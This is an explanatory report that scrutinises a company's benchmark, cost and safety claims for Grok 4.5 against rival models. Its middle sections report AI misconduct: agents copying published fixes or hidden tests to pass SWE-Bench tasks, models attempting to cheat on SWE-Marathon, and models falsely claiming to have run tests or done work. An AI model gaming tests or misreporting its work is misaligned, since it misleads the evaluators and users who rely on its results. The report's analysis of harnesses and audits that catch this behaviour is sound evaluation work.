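A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks a model might face. With other tasks of the same kind, or a second attempt at the same ones, the score would come out a little higher or lower. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For a pass rate p over n independent tasks, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

To compare two models, the tester combines their standard errors:

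standard error of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Researchers usually treat a gap between two models' scores as real if it is at least about twice its standard error. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time.

SWE-Marathon has just 20 tasks, because each is a large project that Desai and colleagues estimate would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. They let each model try every task five times, for a total of 100 attempts. SpaceXAI's whole-number percentages fit the same design, so Grok probably succeeded in 29 attempts and Opus in 26. The calculation is:

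- Grok: √(0.29 × 0.71 ÷ 100) = 4.5 points
- Opus: √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 100) = 4.4 points
- Gap: √(4.5² + 4.4²) = 6.3 points

Grok's 3-point lead is less than half a standard error. Two equally good models would score at least 3 points apart more than 60% of the time. The results are compatible with Grok being anywhere from 9 points worse than Opus to 15 points better.

Even a standard error of 6 points is too low, because the formula assumes independent attempts. A model that cannot build a compiler on its first try will probably fail on the other four as well. If all five attempts at a task always had the same outcome, the test would effectively have only 20 results per model, and the standard error of the gap would be 14 points. The true standard error is between 6 and 14 points.

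SpaceXAI nevertheless wrote that Grok was "exceptionally capable" at long engineering tasks and had beaten every other leading model it tested. Grok did get the highest score, but the results cannot show that it is better than Opus at such work. A tester would need about 3,500 independent tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 29% and 26%. Oddly, Fable 5, generally the strongest of the three, came last with 24%, but chance could easily have produced this ranking.

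The same calculation is possible for three other tests whose size is known. For APEX-SWE, the table uses Mercor's overall score for Opus.

| Test | Sample per model | Grok's lead | Standard error of the gap | Lead ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 100 attempts | +3.0 points | 6.3 points | 0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 tasks | +4.4 points | 5.9 points | 0.8 |
| APEX-SWE | 200 tasks | +5.9 points | 5.0 points | 1.2 |
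| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 tasks | −4.5 points | 2.5 points | −1.8 |

All four gaps are smaller than two standard errors, and the one that comes closest is in Opus's favour. Both models faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise, but SpaceXAI has not published results for individual tasks. The standard error also does not account for differences in harness or effort.

FrontierSWE's results need to be considered separately because they measure dominance rather than a pass rate. The benchmark has only 17 tasks, according to Desai and colleagues. If each counts equally, one task is worth nearly 6 points, more than Grok's 5-point lead over Opus.

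Winning seven tests out of ten is not strong evidence that Grok is better. If the models were equally good and each test were a coin toss, Grok would win at least seven about 17% of the time. SpaceXAI also chose which tests to publish.

### The 25-point gap on FalseClaimBench

Of the ten tests, FalseClaimBench has by far the largest gap between the two models. After a model finishes a task, the grader compares the model's report with the files. If a model reports that it ran the tests and fixed the failures but never ran them, the report counts against it. SpaceXAI found that 84% of Grok's reports were entirely true, compared with 59% of Opus's.

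Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large, which would be nearly three standard errors even with only 50 tasks. The design of the test is a bigger concern, because SpaceXAI has not published the tasks, the grader or the number of attempts. SpaceXAI could also have trained Grok on similar tasks, which would have given it an advantage over Opus.

Anthropic advertised honesty as one of the main improvements in Opus 4.8. It reported that the model was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. That does not contradict SpaceXAI's result, since a model can point out flaws in its code and still claim to have run a command it never ran. An outside tester would have to run Grok 4.5 and Opus on the same tasks to settle how they compare on honesty.

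### Agents that look up the answer

The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from the history of real projects, so the correct solutions to many of them are on the internet. Vellum, a company that makes tools for AI developers, described the benchmark as the field's closest thing to a coding test that resists memorisation, but an agent with web access may be able to look up a fix during the test without having memorised it. This is another form of reward hacking, and it can raise the agent's score.

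Jain measured how often it happened. Cursor had an AI auditor read the full records of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 at max effort, without telling it which had passed. The auditor concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The two most common methods were:

- **Searching the web (57% of attempts):** Opus found the accepted change or the corrected file online and reproduced it almost word for word.
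- **Searching the project's history (9% of attempts):** the test environment contained the project's version history, including the later change that fixed the bug, and Opus extracted the solution from there.

In one of the more blatant cases, an agent found a copy of the benchmark online that included the hidden tests and the reference solution. On SWE-Bench Multilingual, an agent tried to reproduce a bug in the program jq, but the version on its test machine was newer than the fix. When the bug didn't appear, the agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and became more inclined to search for the answer.

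Cursor built a stricter harness to prevent this. Before the agent starts, the harness replaces the version history with a single snapshot of the project, and it restores the original only for grading. It also blocks internet access except to approved sites that supply the software packages a project needs. The Center for AI Safety uses similar controls in its tests, hiding the history and blocking GitHub, where many of the original fixes are stored.

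Under these controls, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor competes with Anthropic and had agreed to work with SpaceX, so it had a motive to make Opus look bad. But it also published a larger drop for its own model, which makes the study more credible.

Opus's score fell by only 14 percentage points when it could no longer look up the answers. If 63% of its successes were copied, they made up about 55% of all tasks, so Opus must have been able to solve most of those tasks by itself. Some of the drop may have come from blocking legitimate research, such as reading a software library's documentation.

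The table lists Grok's scores beside all the available results for Opus at max effort. SpaceXAI states in a footnote that it used Cursor's controls on SWE-Bench Pro. It probably used them only for Grok, because the 69.2% score for Opus comes from Anthropic.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Opus, Anthropic's test | Opus, Cursor's standard harness | Opus, Cursor's strict harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7% | 69.2% | 87.1% | 73.0% |
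| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 78.0% | 84.4% | 91.2% | 82.0% |

If Grok's SWE-Bench Pro score came from the strict harness, it should be compared with Opus's 73.0%. Opus's lead then grows from 4.5 points to 8.3, which is more than three standard errors and so very unlikely to be due to chance.

On SWE-Bench Multilingual, Grok may have run without the strict controls. SpaceXAI lists GPT-5.5 at 77.8% on that test, which is its score in Cursor's standard harness; it scored 74.4% in the strict one. If Grok also ran in the standard harness, Opus's comparable score is 91.2%, and its lead is 13 points. If Grok ran with the strict controls, the lead is 4 points. Opus leads either way, so these two tests are the best evidence in the card against the claim of "exceeding Opus".

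However, Grok 4.5 overtook Opus 4.8 when Mercor extended SWE-bench Verified, an older test of the same kind, with held-out tasks. Opus scored 88.5% on the original and 63.3% on Mercor's version, while Grok went from 81.7% to 70.7%. Opus may have benefited more from public solutions, or Mercor's tasks may suit Grok better. Mercor sells private test data, so it gains when public benchmarks look unreliable.

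SWE-Bench Pro also has faulty tasks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that they make up about 30% of the benchmark. In one, the instructions ask for a line of text that starts with a single space, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Other tasks have tests so weak that an unfinished solution can pass. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI had a reason to look for faults, because its GPT-5.5 had the lowest SWE-Bench Pro score in SpaceXAI's card, but it had five software engineers review each suspect task.

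Broken tasks also make copying more valuable. An agent that reads the original fix can learn about the second space, while one that works only from the instructions cannot. Opus may therefore have lost points under Cursor's controls on tasks that no agent could have solved fairly.

SWE-Marathon was designed to prevent shortcuts. Before each task was accepted, an agent looked for ways to pass it without doing the work. The models could not see the final tests, and six of the 20 tasks had no internet access. An audit of 1,300 attempts found some move towards cheating in 13.8% of them, but none of the cheating identified earned credit. GPT-5.5 submitted work with a clear cheat in 26% of its attempts, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.7. The study did not include Grok 4.5.

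### What changed between 14 and 20 July

SpaceXAI left all of Grok's coding scores unchanged when it revised the card. It added FrontierSWE and the engineering tests, included more rival models and corrected some of the effort labels. It also replaced a score of 0% for Opus on a cybersecurity test with 78.1%. Several other changes affect the comparisons with Grok:

| Entry | Card of 14 July | Card of 20 July |
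|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on APEX-SWE | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| Model listed at 44% on DeepSWE 1.1 | Grok 4.3 | GLM 5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 on FalseClaimBench | 65% | Removed |
| Grok 4.5 on DeepSearchQA | 85.3% | 38.4% |
| Opus 4.8 on DeepSearchQA | 84.8% | 40.7% |

Fable 5's lower score reflects a change in the product. The 65.5% in Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) is for the June version. Anthropic added a filter for cybersecurity risks before putting the model back on sale on 1 July. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* explains that the filter also catches harmless coding and debugging requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. Fable's observability score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%, while its integration score fell by only 2 points. SpaceXAI was right to use the new figure, because it describes the model customers could buy. The new figure also cut Fable's lead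 over Grok from 14.3 points to 3.6.

The DeepSWE change appears to correct a labelling error. SpaceXAI's launch post had already listed Z.ai's GLM 5.2 at 44%. The wrong label in the first card made Grok 4.5 appear only 9 points better than Grok 4.3 on that test.

SpaceXAI did not explain why it removed GPT-5.5 from FalseClaimBench. GPT-5.5's 65% had been the closest score to Grok's, so removing it makes Grok's lead look larger.

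The revision also seems to have introduced an error. DeepSearchQA tests whether a model can answer questions that require several searches. The revised scores for Grok and Opus, 38.4% and 40.7%, are identical to their RelBench scores, which had already appeared in the first card. SpaceXAI probably copied the RelBench numbers by mistake, because two new results are very unlikely to match those of an unrelated test to a tenth of a point. It may also have rerun DeepSearchQA, since it added a note that it had used its own implementation. If the revised scores were copied, the original ones are the better guide, and they put Grok half a point ahead of Opus.

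## What independent tests found on ability, cost and accuracy

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published the first outside results on release day. Its report, *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026), gave the model 54 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 (60), Opus 4.8 (56) and GPT-5.5 (55). That was 16 points above Grok 4.3 and higher than any model from Google or any model with public weights at the time.

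### What the 54 points measure

In July the Intelligence Index was a weighted average of ten scores from nine tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced that version, 4.1, on 16 June with these weights:

| Score | Kind of work | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Office work, such as reports and analyses | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs on the command line | 16% |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Customer service for a bank | 14% |
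| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual recall | 8% |
| SciCode | Programming for science | 8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 6% |
| AA-LCR | Questions about long documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Research problems in physics | 6% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoiding wrong answers | 4% |

The top three tests make up half the index, and all require the model to work as an agent, taking many steps with tools. This suited Grok 4.5, because SpaceXAI had trained it mostly on tasks of that kind.

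GDPval-AA has no answer key. A panel of language models compares two models' work on the same task and picks the better one, and Artificial Analysis turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the ratings predict how often one model's work will win:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

Grok 4.5 had a rating of 1,543 and Opus 4.8 had 1,600, which implies that the judges would prefer Grok's work to Opus's about 42% of the time. Artificial Analysis set human performance at 1,000, but the judges are language models and may have different preferences from a human client. The ratings also change as new models are added. Opus 4.8 had a rating of 1,638 in June, and SpaceXAI's model card lists 1,535 for Grok 4.5.

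Grok 4.5 had the highest score of any model on τ³-Banking on release day, passing 33% of the tasks to GPT-5.5's 31%. In each task, the model talks to a simulated customer and must follow the bank's rules, and it passes only if the database ends up in the right state. SpaceXAI quotes the firm's figure for Opus 4.8 as 27.6%. This is one of the clearer cases of Grok "exceeding Opus", though Grok still failed about two-thirds of the tasks.

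Grok 4.5 soon lost fourth place. By 17 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had entered the ranking with a score of 59, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 57 and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Terra with 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

### Why later scores are not comparable

Artificial Analysis has changed the tests several times since July, and Grok 4.5's scores have changed too, although the model is the same. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a new version of τ³-Banking that corrected grading errors, and replaced the graders on three other tests. The firm's page for Grok 4.5 now lists a score of 42.1% on τ³-Banking, up from 33%. The test makes up 14% of the index, so that increase alone would add about 1.3 points to the model's index score. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) described Grok 4.6, at 61, as five points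 better than Grok 4.5, which implies that Grok 4.5 had risen from 54 to about 56.

Other changes are larger. The same page lists Grok 4.5 at 81.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 10.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of harder tasks. Its GDPval-AA rating is now 1,388, but the scale has changed. Version 2.1 of the test sets the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, whereas the July version set human performance at 1,000.

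The current index, version 5.0.1, dropped five of July's nine tests, which had carried 54% of the weight. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists revised versions of the other four, plus five tests that the July index did not include. November scores are therefore not comparable with the July score of 54. The fair way to check Musk's claim is to compare Grok 4.5 with Opus 4.8 on the July version.

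### The Coding Agent Index

Grok 4.5 did better on coding. On Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, it scored 76 in Grok Build, level with GPT-5.5 in Codex and one point behind Fable 5 in Claude Code. It ranked third, ahead of Opus 4.8, which is consistent with the scores in SpaceXAI's model card for two of the index's parts. In July the index gave equal weight to DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA, with three attempts per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*.

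This result dates from July, before Artificial Analysis began checking for reward hacking on this index. In August it started giving zero to attempts that had, for example, copied a published solution. The July scores of all the models may include some such attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol took the lead within days, scoring 80. Artificial Analysis has since replaced or regraded all three tests, so the 76 cannot be compared with its current Coding Agent Index scores.

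### Price and cost per task

SpaceXAI charged much less for Grok 4.5 than its rivals did for models with similar scores. The table combines the firm's mid-July results with list prices, most of them from The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026).

| Model | Intelligence Index | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost per index task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
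| Fable 5 | 60 | $10 | $50 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $5 | $30 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $3 | $15 | $0.94 |
| Opus 4.8 | 56 | $5 | $25 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $5 | $30 | $0.99 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | $2 | $6 | $0.31 |

The last column matters more to a customer than the prices, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them. Artificial Analysis adds up what a model costs to run through the whole index and divides by the number of tasks. For each task, the cost is:

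cost = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

Grok 4.5 wrote about 14,000 output tokens per task. At $6 per million tokens, that output cost $0.084, roughly a quarter of the $0.31 total per task. Input accounts for most of the rest, because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every step.

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each of its 20 steps adds 1,000 more. It reads 5,000 tokens at the first step and 24,000 at the last, for a total of 290,000, of which only 24,000 are new. At $2 per million, that input would cost $0.58. Developers avoid most of this cost through caching, where the provider stores the results of processing the earlier part of the conversation and charges less to reuse them. At the cached price of $0.50 per million that Artificial Analysis reported at launch, the same job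 would cost about $0.18.

SpaceXAI's documentation gives a lower cached price of $0.30, which Artificial Analysis also used in August, so the company may have cut the price after the launch. Long conversations cost more because the rates double to $4 and $12 above 200,000 tokens of input. Osmani warned in *Notes on Grok 4.5* that agents working on large codebases will often pay these higher rates.

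Opus 4.8 cost $1.80 per task, nearly six times as much as Grok 4.5, partly because its output tokens are about four times as expensive and partly because it used more of them. Grok used over 60% fewer output tokens, so Opus must have written at least 35,000 per task. At $25 per million, those cost about $0.88, more than ten times the $0.084 for Grok's output. The $1.80 is for Opus at its maximum effort setting, so customers using the default would pay less.

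Using fewer tokens also saves time. At SpaceXAI's advertised 80 tokens per second, 14,000 tokens take just under three minutes. In June, Artificial Analysis measured 3.7 minutes per task for GPT-5.5 and 6.4 for Opus 4.8.

No model that scored as high as Grok 4.5 was nearly as cheap, but some lower-scoring models cost less. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, released one or two days after Grok 4.5, scored 51 at $0.21 per task.

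### What a coding task costs

Coding tasks are longer and cost more. Artificial Analysis lists Grok 4.5's average cost per task in Grok Build as $2.59 in one place and $2.49 in two others, presumably because of a typing error. Fable 5 averaged $11.80 per task in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 averaged $5.07 in Codex. These figures are based on the public price per token, so a programmer on a monthly plan from Cursor or OpenAI would pay a different amount.

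Artificial Analysis attributed Grok's saving to low prices as well as low token use. Against GPT-5.5, though, all of it came from token use. Dividing the cost by the number of tokens gives the average price each model's user actually paid:

| Model and harness | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Average per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | $2.49 | 1.9 million | $1.31 |
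| GPT-5.5 in Codex | $5.07 | 6.2 million | $0.82 |
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | $11.80 | 7.2 million | $1.64 |

Grok 4.5 cost less overall because it used less than a third as many tokens as GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5's tokens were cheaper on average. GPT-5.5's list prices are two and a half to five times as high, but caching probably lowered its average, since a run that rereads a long history many times consists mostly of discounted tokens.

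### Long jobs in someone else's harness

That economy may depend on Grok Build. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long jobs, such as reproducing a research paper's results or repairing a robot's mapping software. Nearly all the models, including Grok 4.5, ran in the Terminus-2 harness with about 90 minutes per job. The research team came from the Chinese company Tencent and several universities. Tencent's own model, Hy3, did poorly, so the team had no obvious reason to favor Grok.

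The grader divided each job into parts and gave partial credit. Grok 4.5 came first, earning at least 95% of the credit on 13 of the 46 jobs, compared with seven each for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Grok 4.5 averaged 51% credit and completed nine jobs perfectly. The earlier Grok 4.20 did not reach 95% on any job.

This is the best independent result for Grok 4.5, and it suggests that the model can also do well outside Grok Build, contrary to what its DeepSWE scores had suggested. The difference could still be due to chance, because thirteen successes against seven is a gap of 13 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5. The study included no Claude model, so it doesn't show how Grok 4.5 compares with Opus.

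Grok used more tokens than its OpenAI rivals here, averaging 8.9 million per job compared with 4.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. It took slightly fewer steps than Sol (197 compared with 214) but read or wrote about 45,000 tokens per step, more than twice as many as Sol. One possible explanation for the difference from the Coding Agent Index is that Grok Build shortens the conversation in a way that Terminus-2 does not, but the tasks also differ.

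Li and colleagues put the cost per job at $10.95 for Grok and $21.14 for Sol, but Grok's figure looks too low. They charged every input token at full price, and at SpaceXAI's rate of $2 per million, Grok's 8.9 million input tokens per job would cost almost $18. They used prices from June, before Grok 4.5 was on sale, so they may have applied an older model's rate. Even at $18 per job, Grok would have cost about $63 for each job it solved, compared with $139 for Sol.

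### Knowing more and guessing more

On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, Grok 4.5 answered 52% of the questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. But its hallucination rate was also higher, at 54% compared with 25% for Grok 4.3.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test as 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The model cannot search the web. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the firm calculates three numbers:

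accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (all questions − correct)

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate therefore leaves out every question the model got right, so it does not mean that 54% of Grok 4.5's answers were false. The newsletter Handy AI wrongly described it as a rate on "unanswerable questions", because every question has an answer that Grok could have given.

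Grok 4.5 missed 48% of the questions, and 54% of 48% is about 26%. The same calculation for Grok 4.3 is 25% of 65%, or about 16%. Out of every 100 questions:

| Result | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 52 |
| Incorrect | 16 | 26 |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 49 | 22 |
| Index (correct − incorrect) | 18 | 26 |

Grok 4.5 answered 27 more questions than Grok 4.3, for a net increase of 17 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Excluding partial answers, 32% of Grok 4.3's definite answers were wrong, compared with 33% of Grok 4.5's. Users can therefore trust an answer from Grok 4.5 about as much as one from Grok 4.3, but the newer model responds "I don't know" much less often.

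Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The index gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one, and by that standard Grok 4.5 is better. Grok 4.3 is better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right one does good. A programmer who will see an error as soon as the code runs can tolerate the guessing, but a lawyer who asks for the date of a judgment probably cannot.

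Artificial Analysis noted that larger models commonly know more and are more confident, and V9 is three times the size of the previous model. In the Intelligence Index, the gain in accuracy added about 1.4 points, but the higher hallucination rate from increased guessing subtracted about 1.2, so almost all of the 16-point improvement came from other tests.

### SpaceXAI's hallucination rate of 0.98%

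In its model card, SpaceXAI reports a hallucination rate of 0.98% for Grok 4.5, 1.14% for GPT-5.5 and 3.35% for Opus 4.8. The 0.98% is consistent with the 54% because the two tests measure different things under the same name.

SpaceXAI says its measure is how often the model makes unsupported or invented claims in a single response to a request for information. It appears to calculate this rate over everything the model produces, including the correct answers that Artificial Analysis leaves out. If a model receives 1,000 fairly easy questions, answers 980 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, it has answered 1% of the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate under the AA-Omniscience formula is 10 out of 20, or 50%.

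The questions probably also differ. Artificial Analysis chose hard ones, while SpaceXAI describes its own only as "information-seeking". SpaceXAI's grader checks claims against "retrieved or known" facts, and the result appears in a chapter on answering with search tools, so the model may have been able to look up answers. SpaceXAI has not published the questions, their number or the grader's instructions.

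The 0.98% may be a reasonable guide to everyday questions, particularly with search switched on, but it is little help in predicting what Grok 4.5 does when it doesn't know the answer, which the 54% measures. SpaceXAI's lead over Opus on this test also needs an outside check, because the company wrote the test and ran both models.

### What developers found

Developers who tried the model in July mostly found it good, fast and slightly behind the best models. Every's *From Doing to Tending* (2026), a newsletter from a company that also makes AI tools, reported that its staff agreed Grok 4.5 was "an Opus-level model" but disagreed about which version of Opus it matched. In Mike Taylor's test, it did slightly better than Opus 4.8 because it followed every step and returned a finished result, while Opus stopped early or skipped parts. Kieran Klaassen ran it through the company's routine for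 planning, building and reviewing software, and placed it between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He called it "not state of the art, but pretty good for a lot of things".

Even Taylor's view of Grok varied with the task. He rated its slides at about the level of Opus 4.6 or 4.7 and still preferred GPT-5.6 Sol for writing. A map app that Grok built for Every worked but was less polished than apps built by the newest models. The advice to readers was that they probably did not need to change their main model, but Grok was worth using for long assignments where speed and price mattered more than a small gain in quality.

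Osmani, who had been sceptical of earlier versions, found the description "Opus-class" broadly fair. He collected other programmers' experiences rather than testing the model systematically. Matt Holt, who wrote the web server Caddy, built a native iPhone app with Grok 4.5. Gene Kim got noticeably better results on an advanced engineering task, but also a few invented Python errors. Osmani himself saw the model struggle with scrambled Rubik's cube puzzles. He quoted one user's summary, "not the best at anything, and not the cheapest either", as a reasonable expectation, and decided to use the model for fast, low-stakes work.

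The most positive reaction came within hours of the release. *Grok 4.5: xAI Finally Did It*, a post on a developer's personal site, called the model good enough for serious work. The developer had used Grok for years, but for its personality and its ability to search X.

These testers knew which model they were using and tried it on a handful of tasks, so their rankings are impressions. The rankings are still useful because none of the testers worked for Musk, and they noticed things a score doesn't show, such as whether a model finishes the job. Their estimates of Grok 4.5's ability range from the level of Opus 4.5 to just above Opus 4.8.

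## Safety tests and when they were published

Staff at SpaceX and Tesla began using Grok 4.5 in late June, and SpaceXAI released it to the public on 8 July. The model card, which contains the safety results, is dated 14 July, so customers had the model for six days before they could read how it had done on tests of dangerous knowledge or how often it refused harmful requests. SpaceXAI revised the card on 20 July.

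### Release without a card

Handy AI noted on 9 July that Grok 4.5 had no model card, although xAI had published cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) contrasted this with OpenAI, whose system card for GPT-5.6 reported that the model had claimed to have done work it had not done. The article ran on Forkast, a news site that appears to use AI writers. Osmani, who liked Grok 4.5, asked SpaceXAI to publish its safeguards and wrote that he would trust the model with more kinds of work as that information came out. SpaceXAI did not explain why the card was delayed.

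xAI had been slower with Grok 4, which it released in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. It published its first model card that August, together with a safety policy. By July 2026, California law required such disclosures.

### What California requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new frontier model. The act allows a model card to serve as the report, according to an archived copy, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* reports that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law by releasing Grok 4.5 without one. The newsletter does not include a reply from SpaceXAI.

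The argument depends partly on how much computation SpaceXAI used to train the model. The act covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. SpaceXAI has not published a total, and rough estimates range from below that threshold to above it. Grok 4.5 probably qualifies, given how much reinforcement learning it received, but nobody outside the company can confirm this.

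The act's fuller requirements apply to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. SpaceX's revenue is well above that threshold, so the requirements apply to SpaceXAI. In its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, a safety policy last updated on 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) said the policy complied with the act.

The private beta probably did not trigger the duty to publish. Under the act, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. SpaceX owns the developer, and Tesla's staff were testing an unfinished product. The duty most likely began with the public release on 8 July.

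Even the finished card lacks several items on the act's list:

| Required in the transparency report | In the Grok 4.5 card |
|---|---|
| A way to contact the developer | No |
| The model's release date | No, only the card's own date |
| Supported languages | No list |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Yes |
| Results of catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes, for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
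| How far outside evaluators were involved | Not stated for the safety tests |
| Other steps taken under the developer's framework | No mention of the framework |

SpaceXAI may have published the missing items elsewhere on its website, but xAI's earlier *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) did include a contact address, a partial list of languages and a description of outside testing.

Only California's Attorney General can sue over a violation, and the penalty for each is at most $1 million, a small sum for a company that had just raised about $75 billion. The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the same act earlier in the year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged lapse was embarrassing because the act requires so little. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws.

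SpaceXAI is also challenging another California disclosure law, AB 2013, in court. The law requires AI companies to publish high-level summaries of their training data, which the company argues violates its right to free speech. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a trial court refused to suspend the law, and the case went to a federal appeals court. A broad ruling for SpaceXAI could also weaken SB 53. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation opposes the suit, thought the company would probably lose.

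### What xAI's framework requires

In its own framework, xAI promised to review benchmark results and safeguards before deployment, but said only that it "may" publish information such as benchmark results. SpaceXAI could therefore have followed its framework on this point and still missed the legal deadline.

Under the framework, xAI is also supposed to review risks such as a model evading oversight before an "extensive rollout" to its own staff. SpaceXAI has not disclosed whether it did this review before the June beta, or whether it considered the beta extensive. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

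The framework sets two numerical limits for deployment. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

### Ability without safeguards and refusals with them

SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.5's dangerous abilities and its refusals separately. It switched the safeguards off for the ability tests, because a refusal would otherwise be mistaken for a lack of ability. The results indicate how much help a malicious user could get if every safeguard failed. SpaceXAI switched the safeguards on for the refusal tests to measure how often they fail.

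The biology and chemistry tests cover dual-use knowledge, which can serve either medicine or weapons. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory work, and the two WMDP tests measure hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The table adds Grok 4.20's results and the human baselines from the April card.

| Test, without safeguards | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.20 | Human baseline |
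|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 65.5% | 54% | 22% |
| WMDP-Bio | 90.9% | 91% | 61% |
| WMDP-Chem | 87.3% | 90% | 43% |

Grok 4.5 performed about as well as Grok 4.20 on biology knowledge but was clearly better at practical virology problems. According to the April card, the baselines probably understate what an expert can do within a narrow speciality.

In the first version of the card, SpaceXAI wrote that it had run the WMDP tests with the release safeguards. In the revised version, it wrote that the biology and chemistry tests ran without any safeguards unless otherwise noted, but both scores stayed the same. The first description may have been a mistake. If it was correct, the safeguards did not stop the model from answering about nine in ten of the biology questions correctly.

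With safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions, 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions and 97.9% of those about radiological and nuclear weapons. It complied with 1.1% of harmful requests in a broader set, which SpaceXAI translated into six languages. It neither refused nor directed the user to help on 0.5% of prompts about self-harm. SpaceXAI reported that the model mostly kept refusing when users tried to trick it into complying.

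In a test of child safety, Grok 4.5 did not comply with any harmful requests. How reassuring that is depends on the number of requests, which SpaceXAI did not publish. When a tester sees no failures in n independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as:

upper limit (95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 100 requests the limit would be 3%, and with 3,000 it would be 0.1%.

SpaceXAI described its safeguards as "high-precision and non-intrusive", meaning that they seldom block legitimate work. It said it had checked this by pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones, but outside cybersecurity it did not report how often Grok refused the harmless ones, so the card doesn't show how often the model would refuse a biologist's ordinary question about a virus.

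### What "sub-threshold" means

SpaceXAI called Grok 4.5's dual-use knowledge "solid but sub-threshold" and concluded that the model would give an already-trained person limited practical help. It did not state the threshold. A threshold based on the human baselines would be far too low, since Grok 4.5 scored about three times the virology baseline, which Grok 4 had already beaten in 2025.

The framework does not give a number either. Its limit of 1 in 20 applies to the share of restricted questions a model answers with safeguards on, so it measures refusals rather than knowledge. Grok 4.5 seems to meet that limit, since it failed to refuse about 1 in 48 dangerous biology questions and 1 in 30 dangerous chemistry questions. But SpaceXAI did not confirm that these were the questions the framework refers to, which xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

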